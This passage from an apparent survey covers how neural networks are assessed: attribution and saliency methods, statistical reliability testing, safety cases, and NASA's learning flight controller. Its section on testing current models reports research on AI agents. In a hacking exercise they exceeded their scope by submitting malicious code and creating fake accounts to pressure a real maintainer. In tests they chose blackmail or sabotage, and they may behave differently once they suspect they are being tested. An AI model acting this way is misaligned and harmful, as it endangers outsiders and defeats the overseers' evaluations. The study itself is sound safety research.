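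The connection-weight product ranked the inputs most accurately, with an average similarity of 0.92 between its estimated rankings and the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. It was the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly, while the others identified the first few important inputs or none. Garson's measure came last, although it was the one ecologists used most.

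This is good evidence for relationships like the simulated ones, but it can't establish that the product works in general, because the product fails completely on exclusive-or. According to *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019), the weight-based measures were developed for networks with one hidden layer and are unlikely to work well in deeper ones, where a unit that stays off contributes nothing however large its outgoing weights are. Even so, recent applied work such as *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* still relies on Garson's measure.

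Even a good measure gives some score to an irrelevant input, because training picks up chance patterns. Olden and Jackson had proposed a randomisation test for this in 2002. Kingston and colleagues used a variation of it:

1. Train the network and record the connection-weight product of each input.
2. Shuffle the target values among the training examples, which destroys any real relationship with the inputs.
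3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record its products.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times.
5. Keep an input only if its original product exceeds 95 per cent of its products from the shuffled data.

They tried this on an artificial time series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus noise. The network received the previous 15 values. After several rounds of testing, removing inputs and retraining, the procedure kept exactly the right three. With back-propagation, their final products were 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57, close to the true coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5.

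The most useful result for an engineer came from comparing the final network with an earlier one that still had all 15 inputs. Their errors on the noisy data were almost equal, at 0.544 for the final network and 0.542 for the earlier one. But the earlier network's two largest products, about 3.5 each, belonged to the values 12 and 13 steps back, which played no part in the series, so an engineer who looked only at the error would have chosen the wrong network.

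The products may exaggerate how wrong it was, though. Kingston and colleagues also report that the two networks' outputs nearly coincided, which would be odd if one of them relied so heavily on irrelevant inputs. That network's hidden units were nonlinear, so large weights may have had little effect on the output. Perturbing the two suspicious inputs would have shown how much the network relied on them.

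### What a ranking leaves out

An engineer can use a ranking to spot when a network relies on an input it should not use, or to see which sensor most needs a backup. But a ranking assigns one number to each input, and some of what a network does can't be divided among individual inputs.

Suppose an alarm should sound only when temperature and pressure are both high. When both are low, changing either one alone has no effect, so perturbation gives both a score of zero. When both are high, lowering either one stops the alarm, so each appears to control it completely. Neither pair of scores shows that the alarm requires both to be high.

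Scores based on recorded cases also reveal little about conditions far from the data. If a hidden unit turns on only above 60 degrees and no record exceeds 40, every derivative through that unit will be close to zero. Temperature may then rank low even though a fire would sharply change the system's output. Measures based on weights include that unit, but they can't show at what temperature it turns on.

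A score also doesn't show why an input matters. A high blood-sugar reading is weaker evidence of diabetes in someone who has just eaten, so a network that predicts diabetes may lower its estimate for patients who ate recently. A recent meal then gets a negative score, although eating does not protect against diabetes. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses a diabetes example to argue that interpreting scores of this kind requires information about causes.

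### Sharing out the credit

Modern attribution methods, which divide the credit for a single answer among the inputs, developed from the same ideas. Many adapt derivatives to images. The best-known alternative uses the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The inputs take the place of the members, and the score of input i is

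φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that does not include i, and v(S) is the output one would expect from knowing only the inputs in S. In other words, one reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much the expected output changes when i appears, and averages over every possible order. This takes interactions into account, since i appears in every possible company. SHAP, a widely used program from 2017, computes approximate scores of this kind.

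Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show that they can mislead even in a tiny model. It has two on-off inputs:

| x1, x2 | Output |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. As long as x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is, so x1 settles the answer. If all four cases are equally likely, the expected output is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 1.25 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are. The scores are therefore

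φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The measure assigns no importance to the input that determines the output and all of it to the irrelevant input. Garson's measure failed because it ignored the signs of the weights, whereas here the signs make two real effects cancel.

The scores correctly describe how the expected output changes as one learns the inputs, but a loan officer who sees a zero beside "income" will conclude that income played no part. Létoffé and colleagues blame the definition of v and propose a different one, based on whether the known inputs guarantee the answer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that every method of this sort depends on choices, such as what it means for an input to be absent, so a ranking means little unless its author states those choices.

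### Checks on saliency maps

A saliency map shows an attribution as a picture in which brighter areas have higher scores. The simplest kind shows the size of the derivative for each pixel. A map that highlights the tumour in a scan can look convincing even if the method simply highlights edges, including the tumour's.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check for this. The tester replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compares the new maps with the original. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Some popular methods failed this check. Hooker and colleagues devised another, which removes the pixels a method ranks highest and retrains the network. If those pixels mattered, accuracy should fall sharply. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts that several methods did little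 better than random rankings. It adds that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort such tests, since a photograph full of grey squares is unlike anything in ordinary training data.

The first of these problems persists. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the randomisation check to a network that recognises crop diseases. After the final classifying layer was randomised, maps from SmoothGrad, which averages derivatives over noisy copies of an image, still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals. Maps from Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of the network, had a correlation of 0.39.

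A map can pass the check without being useful. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed. The researchers then tested whether how strongly a map concentrated on the chest could separate correct findings from false alarms. For one network at the original hospital, when a correct finding was paired with a false alarm, the correct finding had the more concentrated map in 48 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. The correct finding had the higher confidence, measured by how far the network's score lay above the threshold, in 65 per cent of pairs.

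In Hanoi, the concentration of that network's maps carried some information, at 62 per cent, but confidence did better. Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence never improved it by more than about one percentage point at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. The study counts against using the maps as an automatic alarm, but it does not show that they are worthless to an expert, because a radiologist might notice subtler things than whether a map stays on the chest.

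*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared maps with an expert's outline of the tumour and found that the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 25.5 per cent of scans at best. This comparison alone can't show whether the maps were wrong about the networks, or were right and the networks relied on something other than the tumour.

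Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoided this by building networks whose behaviour they knew in advance. All the methods they tried did well on a plain weighted sum. When one input cancelled another, methods based on derivatives could give both a score of zero, while a Shapley method did much better. They also trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The simplest method, deleting each word in turn, put all of the score on the trigger. Shapley sampling put 67 per cent there. Integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives on a straight path from a blank input to the real one, put only 4 per cent there, possibly because the points along that path do not correspond to real words. The test suits deletion because a single word controls the reply. If several words can each produce the same effect, deleting them one at a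 time can miss them, just as removing hidden units one at a time can miss units that duplicate each other.

Newer methods for language models do somewhat better. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method beat a standard approach in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11 per cent on average. The comparisons were perturbation tests, so the doubts about altered inputs apply to them too.

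Several methods can rank features similarly and still predict their effects poorly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested three methods on features that a sparse autoencoder had found inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used SHAP and two gradient methods to score the features for a small classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive, then changed the features and measured the effect on GPT-2's own output. The three methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and the methods did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. The methods could pick out the features that changed when the researchers added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, but did barely better than chance when the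 researchers deleted the one word that carried the sentiment.

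## Predicting behaviour from tests

An engineer who cannot explain a network's answers may still be able to measure how often they are wrong. This takes only a set of cases with known answers and a program to count the mistakes. Taylor, Darrah and Moats thought this kind of knowledge, of a network's behaviour, was sufficient for most uses. How well it predicts the next answer depends on how many cases were tested, where they came from and whether the network has changed since.

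### Held-out cases

Before training, the builder sets aside part of the data as a test set, since a network may simply memorise the cases it trains on. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) treats performance on unseen data as the key question for anyone assessing a network. Its guidelines came from a joint project between Aston University and Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships and industrial equipment.

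A test set gives a good estimate of how often a network makes common mistakes. If a network gets 100 of 1,000 held-out cases wrong, its true error rate is very probably between 8 and 12 per cent. But the set has to stay unused until the end. Suppose someone trains 100 networks that merely guess on 100 yes-or-no cases. The best of them will get about 62 right by luck, and a builder who picks it and reports that score will overstate how well it does on new cases. Careful builders therefore choose between networks on one held-out set and measure the chosen one on another.

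The estimate also assumes that the cases in use will resemble the test cases. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a program's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment. The same operating system fails much more often at some sites than at others, and they knew of no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

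### What a clean test shows

Suppose a network passes every one of n independent tests, drawn at random from the cases it will meet. If its true chance of failing on a case is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean result very unlikely, so one can rule out any p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. In a clinic with 20,000 patients a year, that rate could still mean up to 60 wrong answers a year.

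The same bound applies to hours of running. Showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation sets that failure rate as a target, and Littlewood and Strigini call it probably the most frequently quoted requirement of all. It is less extreme than it sounds, because over 30 years a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

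Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see a failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
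| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems cost so much that testers could rarely run more than ten copies. Faster testing helps only if the system makes few decisions. A flight controller makes ten or more decisions a second. A system that made one a day, and that testers could try on ten cases a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing. A diagnostic network might come close to that, but pathologists would have to supply the right answer for every test case, and they work more slowly than ten cases a second.

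Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a different argument. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the chance of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, that gives 91 per cent for the next 100 hours, 50 per cent for the next 1,000 and 9 per cent for the next 10,000. An observer can justify more confidence only by starting with a strong and well-founded belief that the system is good. For ordinary software, that belief might come from a proof or from the record of the firm's earlier products, though they considered the record weak evidence. If a method has succeeded in all five of its previous uses, their formula for such a record gives only a six in seven chance of a sixth success.

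Repairs make behaviour harder to predict, because engineers who fix one fault may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. The problem is more serious in a neural network. Retraining can change every weight, so there is little reason to rely on earlier test results.

Both papers are about ordinary software, so this limit is not specific to neural networks, and it still applies. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. With a neural network, an inspector also can't read through it, as they could with ordinary code, to make up for the tests that nobody had time to run.

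### The pneumonia patients

The bound doesn't hold if the tests don't resemble use, which can happen even when everyone is careful. In the 1990s a group in Pittsburgh wanted to cut the cost of treating pneumonia, which put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987. They aimed to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, as described in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*. Cooper and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die, including a neural network, a rule-learning program, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method equivalent to a single S-shaped unit. They built each model from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested it on another 4,352.

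The network had no real advantage on the study's main measure. Each model picked out the patients most likely to survive, and its error rate was the share of those patients who died. Whether the models picked 10 per cent of the patients or 60, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

The claim that the network was more accurate comes from a later account, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015). It uses a different measure, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

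The danger was clear from one of the rule-learning program's rules, which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they did better than average. Without that treatment they would have been at high risk, so a program that sent them home as low-risk patients would have endangered them.

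The test set could not reveal this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 of the test patients have asthma and 10 of them die, a rate of 5 per cent, while the rate for everyone else is 11 per cent. A network that gives asthmatics a 5 per cent risk is exactly right, and learning the pattern improves its score. But if 20 per cent of the asthmatics would have died at home, sending them home because of the prediction would lead to 40 deaths instead of 10. More held-out records would only have confirmed the 5 per cent, because every patient in them had been in hospital.

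The networks had learned from the same records, so they had very probably picked up the asthma pattern too. Caruana and colleagues explain that the project could have dealt with asthma alone, but the researchers worried about similar patterns that no rule had revealed. With logistic regression, a doctor can check whether the weight for each condition makes sense. A readable model also did not have to be much less accurate. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained one on the same 9,847 patients that added up a separate curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. On the other 4,352 patients, it also scored about 0.86.

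### The tank story

A more famous example is probably a legend. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published a version in 1992, set in the early days of neural networks. The US Army wanted a network that could spot tanks hidden among trees, so researchers photographed a wood with and without tanks and trained a network on some of the pictures. It did well on the rest but failed completely on new photographs. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

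Nobody has traced this story to a documented experiment. The writer Gwern Branwen has collected many versions and found that they disagree about the decade, the army and which feature of the pictures the network relied on. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on tank recognition in about 1960 and suggesting afterwards that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If the story began there, the failure it describes was only his guess.

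The story is still a fair illustration of a real problem. A classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the photographs had the same problem. In the story, the network passes its held-out test because randomly splitting one collection of photographs puts the same accidental pattern in both the training set and the test set. A test set is stronger evidence if somebody else collected it, on another day and with another camera.

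### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers in the 1990s had two technical answers to the gap between testing and use. In both, the network's users watched for inputs to which its test results might not apply.

Novelty detection, which Christopher Bishop proposed for this purpose in 1994, measures how close an input is to the training data. The program centres a bell curve on every training input and averages the curves' heights at the new input. If the average is below a chosen threshold, it warns the user not to trust the network. Suppose the training temperatures were 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and each bell curve has a peak height of 1 and a width (standard deviation) of 2 degrees. At 21 degrees the average height is 0.70. At 35 degrees it is less than a billionth, so the program warns the user, whatever answer the network gives.

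Bayesian error bars, which Bishop's 1995 textbook *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* explains, put a margin on each answer. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the data nearly as well. Where they all give much the same answer, the data have settled the matter, and where they disagree the answer is uncertain. The usual approximation is

σ²(x) = σ²noise + gᵀA⁻¹g

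where σ(x) is the size of the error bar at input x, σ²noise is the random scatter in the data, g lists how much the output changes with each weight, and A measures how sharply the training error rises as the weights move away from their best values. In a model with one weight, y = wx, suppose the data give w = 2 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the noise is 0.3. At x = 1 the error bar is √(0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.32. At x = 10 it is √(0.09 + 1), or about 1.04, because an error in the weight matters ten times as much. Nabney and colleagues cite a proof that such bars are related to how densely the training data cover a region, which connects them to novelty detection.

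The two methods worked less well in practice. Questar, one of the case studies by Nabney and colleagues, was a commercial monitor that tracked sleep from the brain's electrical activity. It was tested thoroughly, with 7,200 samples and trials under clinical conditions. But its error bars did not generalise, which was the same weakness they were supposed to detect. The monitor also tended to classify unfamiliar signals as wakefulness, and the version in use had no check for them. Nobody knew how it would respond to a different make of recorder.

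Even a perfect novelty detector would have missed the pneumonia problem. The training records included asthmatics, so a new patient with asthma would have looked familiar. The treatment that would follow the prediction had changed, but treatment was not among the inputs.

### Systems that go on learning

A test result applies only to the weights that the engineer tested. If a controller with fixed weights runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per 1,000 hours. If the controller instead adjusts its weights every second, no version runs for more than a second, so this bound does not apply to any version.

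Engineers can reasonably treat the whole system, including its learning rule, as the thing under test, but each test then has to cover a whole history of learning as well as a single input. A lift that behaved well after a month in an office block has been tested on one such history, and a month in a hospital would be another. Butler and Finelli found that even systems that stay the same need an impractical amount of evidence. They remark that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers need still more, because they must estimate that chance separately for each moment of interest.

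Nabney and colleagues proposed monitoring networks in use, then retraining and revalidating them when their inputs drift. NASA developed a tool that tracked a network's confidence during flight. An operator can use such monitoring to detect that a past test no longer applies, but it doesn't replace the test.

### Is a failure rate enough?

Nabney and colleagues concluded that any assessment of a neural network is "necessarily statistical". They thought this might even be an advantage, since a safety case, the reasoned argument that a system is acceptably safe, usually has to put a limit on the probability of failure. One could argue that engineers have never had any other kind of knowledge. Steel manufacturers pull samples until they break, and builders rely on the figures without anyone inspecting every crystal in a beam.

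A beam that holds twenty tonnes will also hold ten, so a bridge builder can use one severe test to cover many milder cases, and can allow a generous safety margin. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software mostly lacks such a scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events and not when some load gets too high. A network of S-shaped units is smoother than most programs, since a tiny change in its input can't make the output jump. But the output may still change a great deal between one test case and the next, and no test case counts as the heaviest load.

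The other objection is that a failure rate doesn't show which case will fail. Suppose a network that detects pedestrians passes 1,000 tests, ten of them in fog. Its overall failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, but that figure is of little use to someone driving in fog. Ten passes are compatible with a failure rate in fog of up to 26 per cent, because a network with that rate would still pass all ten tests about 5 per cent of the time.

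The manufacturer can run more tests in fog, and tests can give a rate for any group of cases that somebody thinks to check. In the pneumonia project, a printed rule drew attention to asthma, which no test score would have done. This seems the best argument for combining the two kinds of evidence. Reading a network, even badly, can suggest where to test, and testing can then show whether the suspicion was right.

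So a rate is enough for some decisions. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk to patients, and a few thousand cases might settle the question. It is not enough where one failure would be a catastrophe, since no feasible test can reach the number required, or where the failures fall on people whom nobody has counted separately. (Matthias rejects statistical assurance for learning systems more generally.)

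### Testing current models

Designers can test language models in a way they could not test older networks, by asking them what they think of an action before they take it. An incident in July 2026 showed that the answer may be a poor guide to what a model will do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had set several models a hacking exercise with access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

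Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the record just before the attack and edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. From each edited version, they let the model carry on with the task and, separately, asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

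The evidence changed the answers but not the conduct. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but after 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

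Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. In its written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mainly objected that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might well attack where attacking was easier. This difference appears only in the reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify it.

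The zero for Opus 5.5 is also doubtful because the 3/n bound assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising tests. The GPT-6 Astra figure has the opposite problem. In 89 per cent of runs, that model stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed them. AISI has noted that its separate tests for sabotage could also miss a sophisticated model that misbehaves only when it is confident of success.

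Developers can also spoil a test by training on it, as they can with held-out data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used tests in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent.

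However, training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little of it. They got an equally good test score by training on a far smaller set of conversations in which the model only advised people facing ethical dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on an audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never trained on such scenarios.

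## Justifying safety without reading the weights

Regulators want more than a failure rate measured in tests. Safety engineers also have to present a safety case, which argues that the rate and whatever else they know show that the system is safe enough for its job. Defence Standard 00-55, which the British Ministry of Defence issued for safety-related software, describes the safety case as "a well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence". Justifying a system in this sense means giving reasons that an independent assessor can check. An explanation of how the system works could be one of those reasons, but the definition does not require one.

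Work on a safety case begins with hazards, the situations in which the system could hurt someone. Engineers can find them by going through the system's outputs with a list of guide words, such as "none", "more", "late" and "reverse", and asking what would happen in each case. For an aircraft's flight controller, "more" could mean a command that drives a control surface as far as it will go. The engineers then estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, and show that the design prevents it or limits the harm.

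The standard divides the safety argument into evidence from testing and evidence from analysis of the software itself. A network is as easy to test as any other program, but an analyst can base very little of the argument on its weights.

### Four criteria for a network

In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, computer scientists at the University of York, set out what a safety case for a neural network would have to show. The top goal, supported by four criteria, is that the network is "acceptably safe to perform a specified function" in its safety-critical setting.

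| Criterion | What it requires | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mapping | The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it | Analysis of units and weights |
| Predictable and repeatable behaviour | Further learning does not spoil answers that were already right | Limits on learning, based on the hazards |
| Tolerance of faulty inputs | Inputs outside the specified set do no harm | A filter that detects and suppresses them |
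| No hazardous outputs | Outputs stay within a safe set, whatever the input | A monitor, or fixed bounds on the output |

For the first criterion, Kurd and Kelly would accept a showing that the network has learned only part of its intended function, provided that the engineers have identified and dealt with every hazard in that part. They allow this because it may be impossible to show that a network has learned the whole function.

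They do not accept explanations that come only from querying the network, such as those from TREPAN and sensitivity analysis, because the network remains a black box. An assessor who tested the two hand-made exclusive-or networks from the first section on only the four standard inputs would have approved both. But when a faulty sensor delivers 0.6 on both lines, at most one of them can be right.

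This is a good objection to relying on queries for the first criterion, but it doesn't show that anyone has to understand the weights. Thrun's method for proving rules uses the weights in its calculations, and its proofs hold even if nobody can say what any hidden unit stands for. The fourth criterion needs even less, because an engineer can limit an output without looking inside the network.

Kurd and Kelly saw no existing network that met all four criteria for a demanding role. They cite *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*, an extensive review that Lisboa wrote in 2001 for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety. Networks in safety-related work still had only advisory roles, so the safety case could rely on a person to catch a bad recommendation. The international standard IEC 61508 accepted such techniques only at the lowest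 of its four levels of safety integrity.

### Assessing how a network was made

Another approach is to examine how the developers worked. Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships and equipment, had a commercial reason to try this. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, explains that it saw neural networks as a potential new market, but most of its usual methods for assessing software no longer covered every aspect of safety. Its credibility would suffer if a system it had certified failed.

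Nabney and colleagues describe this project's guidelines, under which assessors check both that the development was planned and controlled and that the finished network passes its tests and meets its specification. Neither check is enough alone. The training data count as part of the program, so developers have to control them as carefully as any other project document. Developers also have to record the random numbers used to start the training, so that someone else can repeat it.

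The assessors tried the guidelines on two projects and mostly found ordinary lapses, which an assessor can discover without looking at the weights. The developers of Questar, the sleep monitor, had set performance targets only at the end, and nobody had asked clinicians how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The other project was an early prototype that would set a car engine's ignition timing and fuel injection. Its requirements had no order of priority, and its developers had not tested their assumption that the noise in the data was the same everywhere.

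Nabney and colleagues concluded that developers who work methodically should be able to validate a network about as effectively as conventional software. Two cases are weak support for this, since one was a diagnostic aid and the other had so far addressed only a sub-problem. A team can also follow every step and still produce an unsafe network, which is why Kurd and Kelly wanted evidence mainly about the product. The guidelines also excluded networks that control something directly because, as Paven notes, stability had been proved only for special cases.

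### Building in the limits

Kurd and Kelly went on to design a network whose safety would be easier to argue for. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applied it to jet engines, and *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) described a version that could keep learning after certification. This version represents what it has learned as fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, and its learning has to stay within limits set by hazard analysis.

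In an invented example, one rule sets the fuel flow for a warm engine and another for a hot one, and the output is the average of the two, weighted by how far each applies. The safety limits allow learning to set the warm rule's value anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent and the hot rule's from 40 to 50. If the engine counts as 0.7 warm and 0.3 hot, the lowest possible output is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 per cent, and the highest is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78. An assessor can rely on this range without knowing what the network will learn.

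This approach requires engineers to say what the rules are about. They can do this for temperature and fuel, but hardly for the pixels of a photograph. Outside such special designs, the problem of showing that a neural network is safe remained unsolved for a long time. Hessami and Sutherland (2019) wrote in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* that engineers still considered it impossible to prove neural networks acceptably safe in applications such as autonomous vehicles.

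### NASA's learning flight controller

A network that controls an aircraft and keeps learning in flight is about the hardest case for any of these approaches. NASA flew one on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. It was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable by adjusting to the damage.

The programme's first network replaced tables of aerodynamic data and did not learn in flight. Its builders trained it on data for the aircraft with square engine nozzles, but by then the aircraft had round ones. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that the team realised this only after the 1999 flights, in which the aircraft had handled poorly in pitch (nose up and down). Reading the weights would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the network had learned its data well enough. Checking which data file was used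 for training might have revealed it, and the Lloyd's Register guidelines call for control over that choice of file.

When the programme resumed, the team left the mistake in place to see whether a learning system could find it. In the summer of 2003, a second network learned during flight from a program that estimated the aircraft's aerodynamics. The aircraft recorded the network's output but did not use it for control. The estimated effect of the angle of attack on pitch differed from the first network's value by more than 50 per cent, and two separate manoeuvres gave almost the same correction. Letting a network learn without giving it control of the aircraft is a safe way to start a record of its performance, and it takes few resources.

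In the next version, the network's output did reach the controls. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe how it worked:

1. The pilot moves the stick, and a reference model calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would respond.
2. A conventional controller uses a simplified model of the aircraft to work out which movements of the control surfaces should produce that response.
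3. The real aircraft responds a little differently, so the controller adds a correction based on the error.
4. The network adds a further correction, and its weights keep changing until the error is small.

For each axis (pitch, roll and yaw), the network's correction is a weighted sum

U = W₁B₁ + W₂B₂ + …

where the Bs, known as basis functions, are quantities such as a sensor reading, a command from the pilot or a constant. The designers chose them, and only the weights were learned. Every 0.0125 seconds, each weight changes by

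ΔW = −G (eB + L|e|W) Δt

where e is the error signal, G sets the speed of learning, L is a damping constant and Δt is the time step. The first term in the brackets reduces the error, and the second pulls the weight back towards zero.

### What the proof covered

Because of the damping term, the designers can show that the weights stay within a limit without knowing their values in advance. Suppose that B never exceeds 1 in size and that L is 0.5. Once a weight grows beyond 2, the second term is larger than the first, so every update shrinks the weight, whatever the error. The designers' more general proof uses a method named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It defines a single quantity, similar to energy, that grows with the error and with the distance of the weights from their ideal values. If this quantity must fall whenever it is above a certain level, neither the error nor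 the weights can grow without limit.

This is a strong result because it holds for every course the learning might take, which no amount of testing could establish. But the limit it guarantees may be far higher than a wing or a pilot can withstand. The proof also doesn't cover a computer that has stopped carrying out the equations. That was a real worry here because the network ran on a single research processor, with no second copy to check its output against, whereas the aircraft's normal flight control ran on four redundant channels.

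NASA's tool for tracking the network's confidence relied on the Bayesian error bars described in the previous section. In simulator tests by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, the error bars around the network's output widened sharply when one of the small wings ahead of the main wings failed, then narrowed as the network adapted. Wide error bars are a useful warning, but narrow ones are weaker evidence because they suggest that the weights have settled and don't show that the pilot will be satisfied with the result.

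### The runaway command

The worst failure the team could think of was a runaway command, in which the network's output jumps to an extreme and stays there. The first safeguard was a monitor that tracked about twenty conditions, including speed, altitude, angle of attack and acceleration. If any of them left its permitted range, the flight computers disconnected the network and returned the aircraft to conventional control.

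In simulation, this was not enough. A runaway nose-up command triggered the monitor at 6 g, six times the acceleration of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor was not triggered. The pilot had asked that disconnecting the network never add more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

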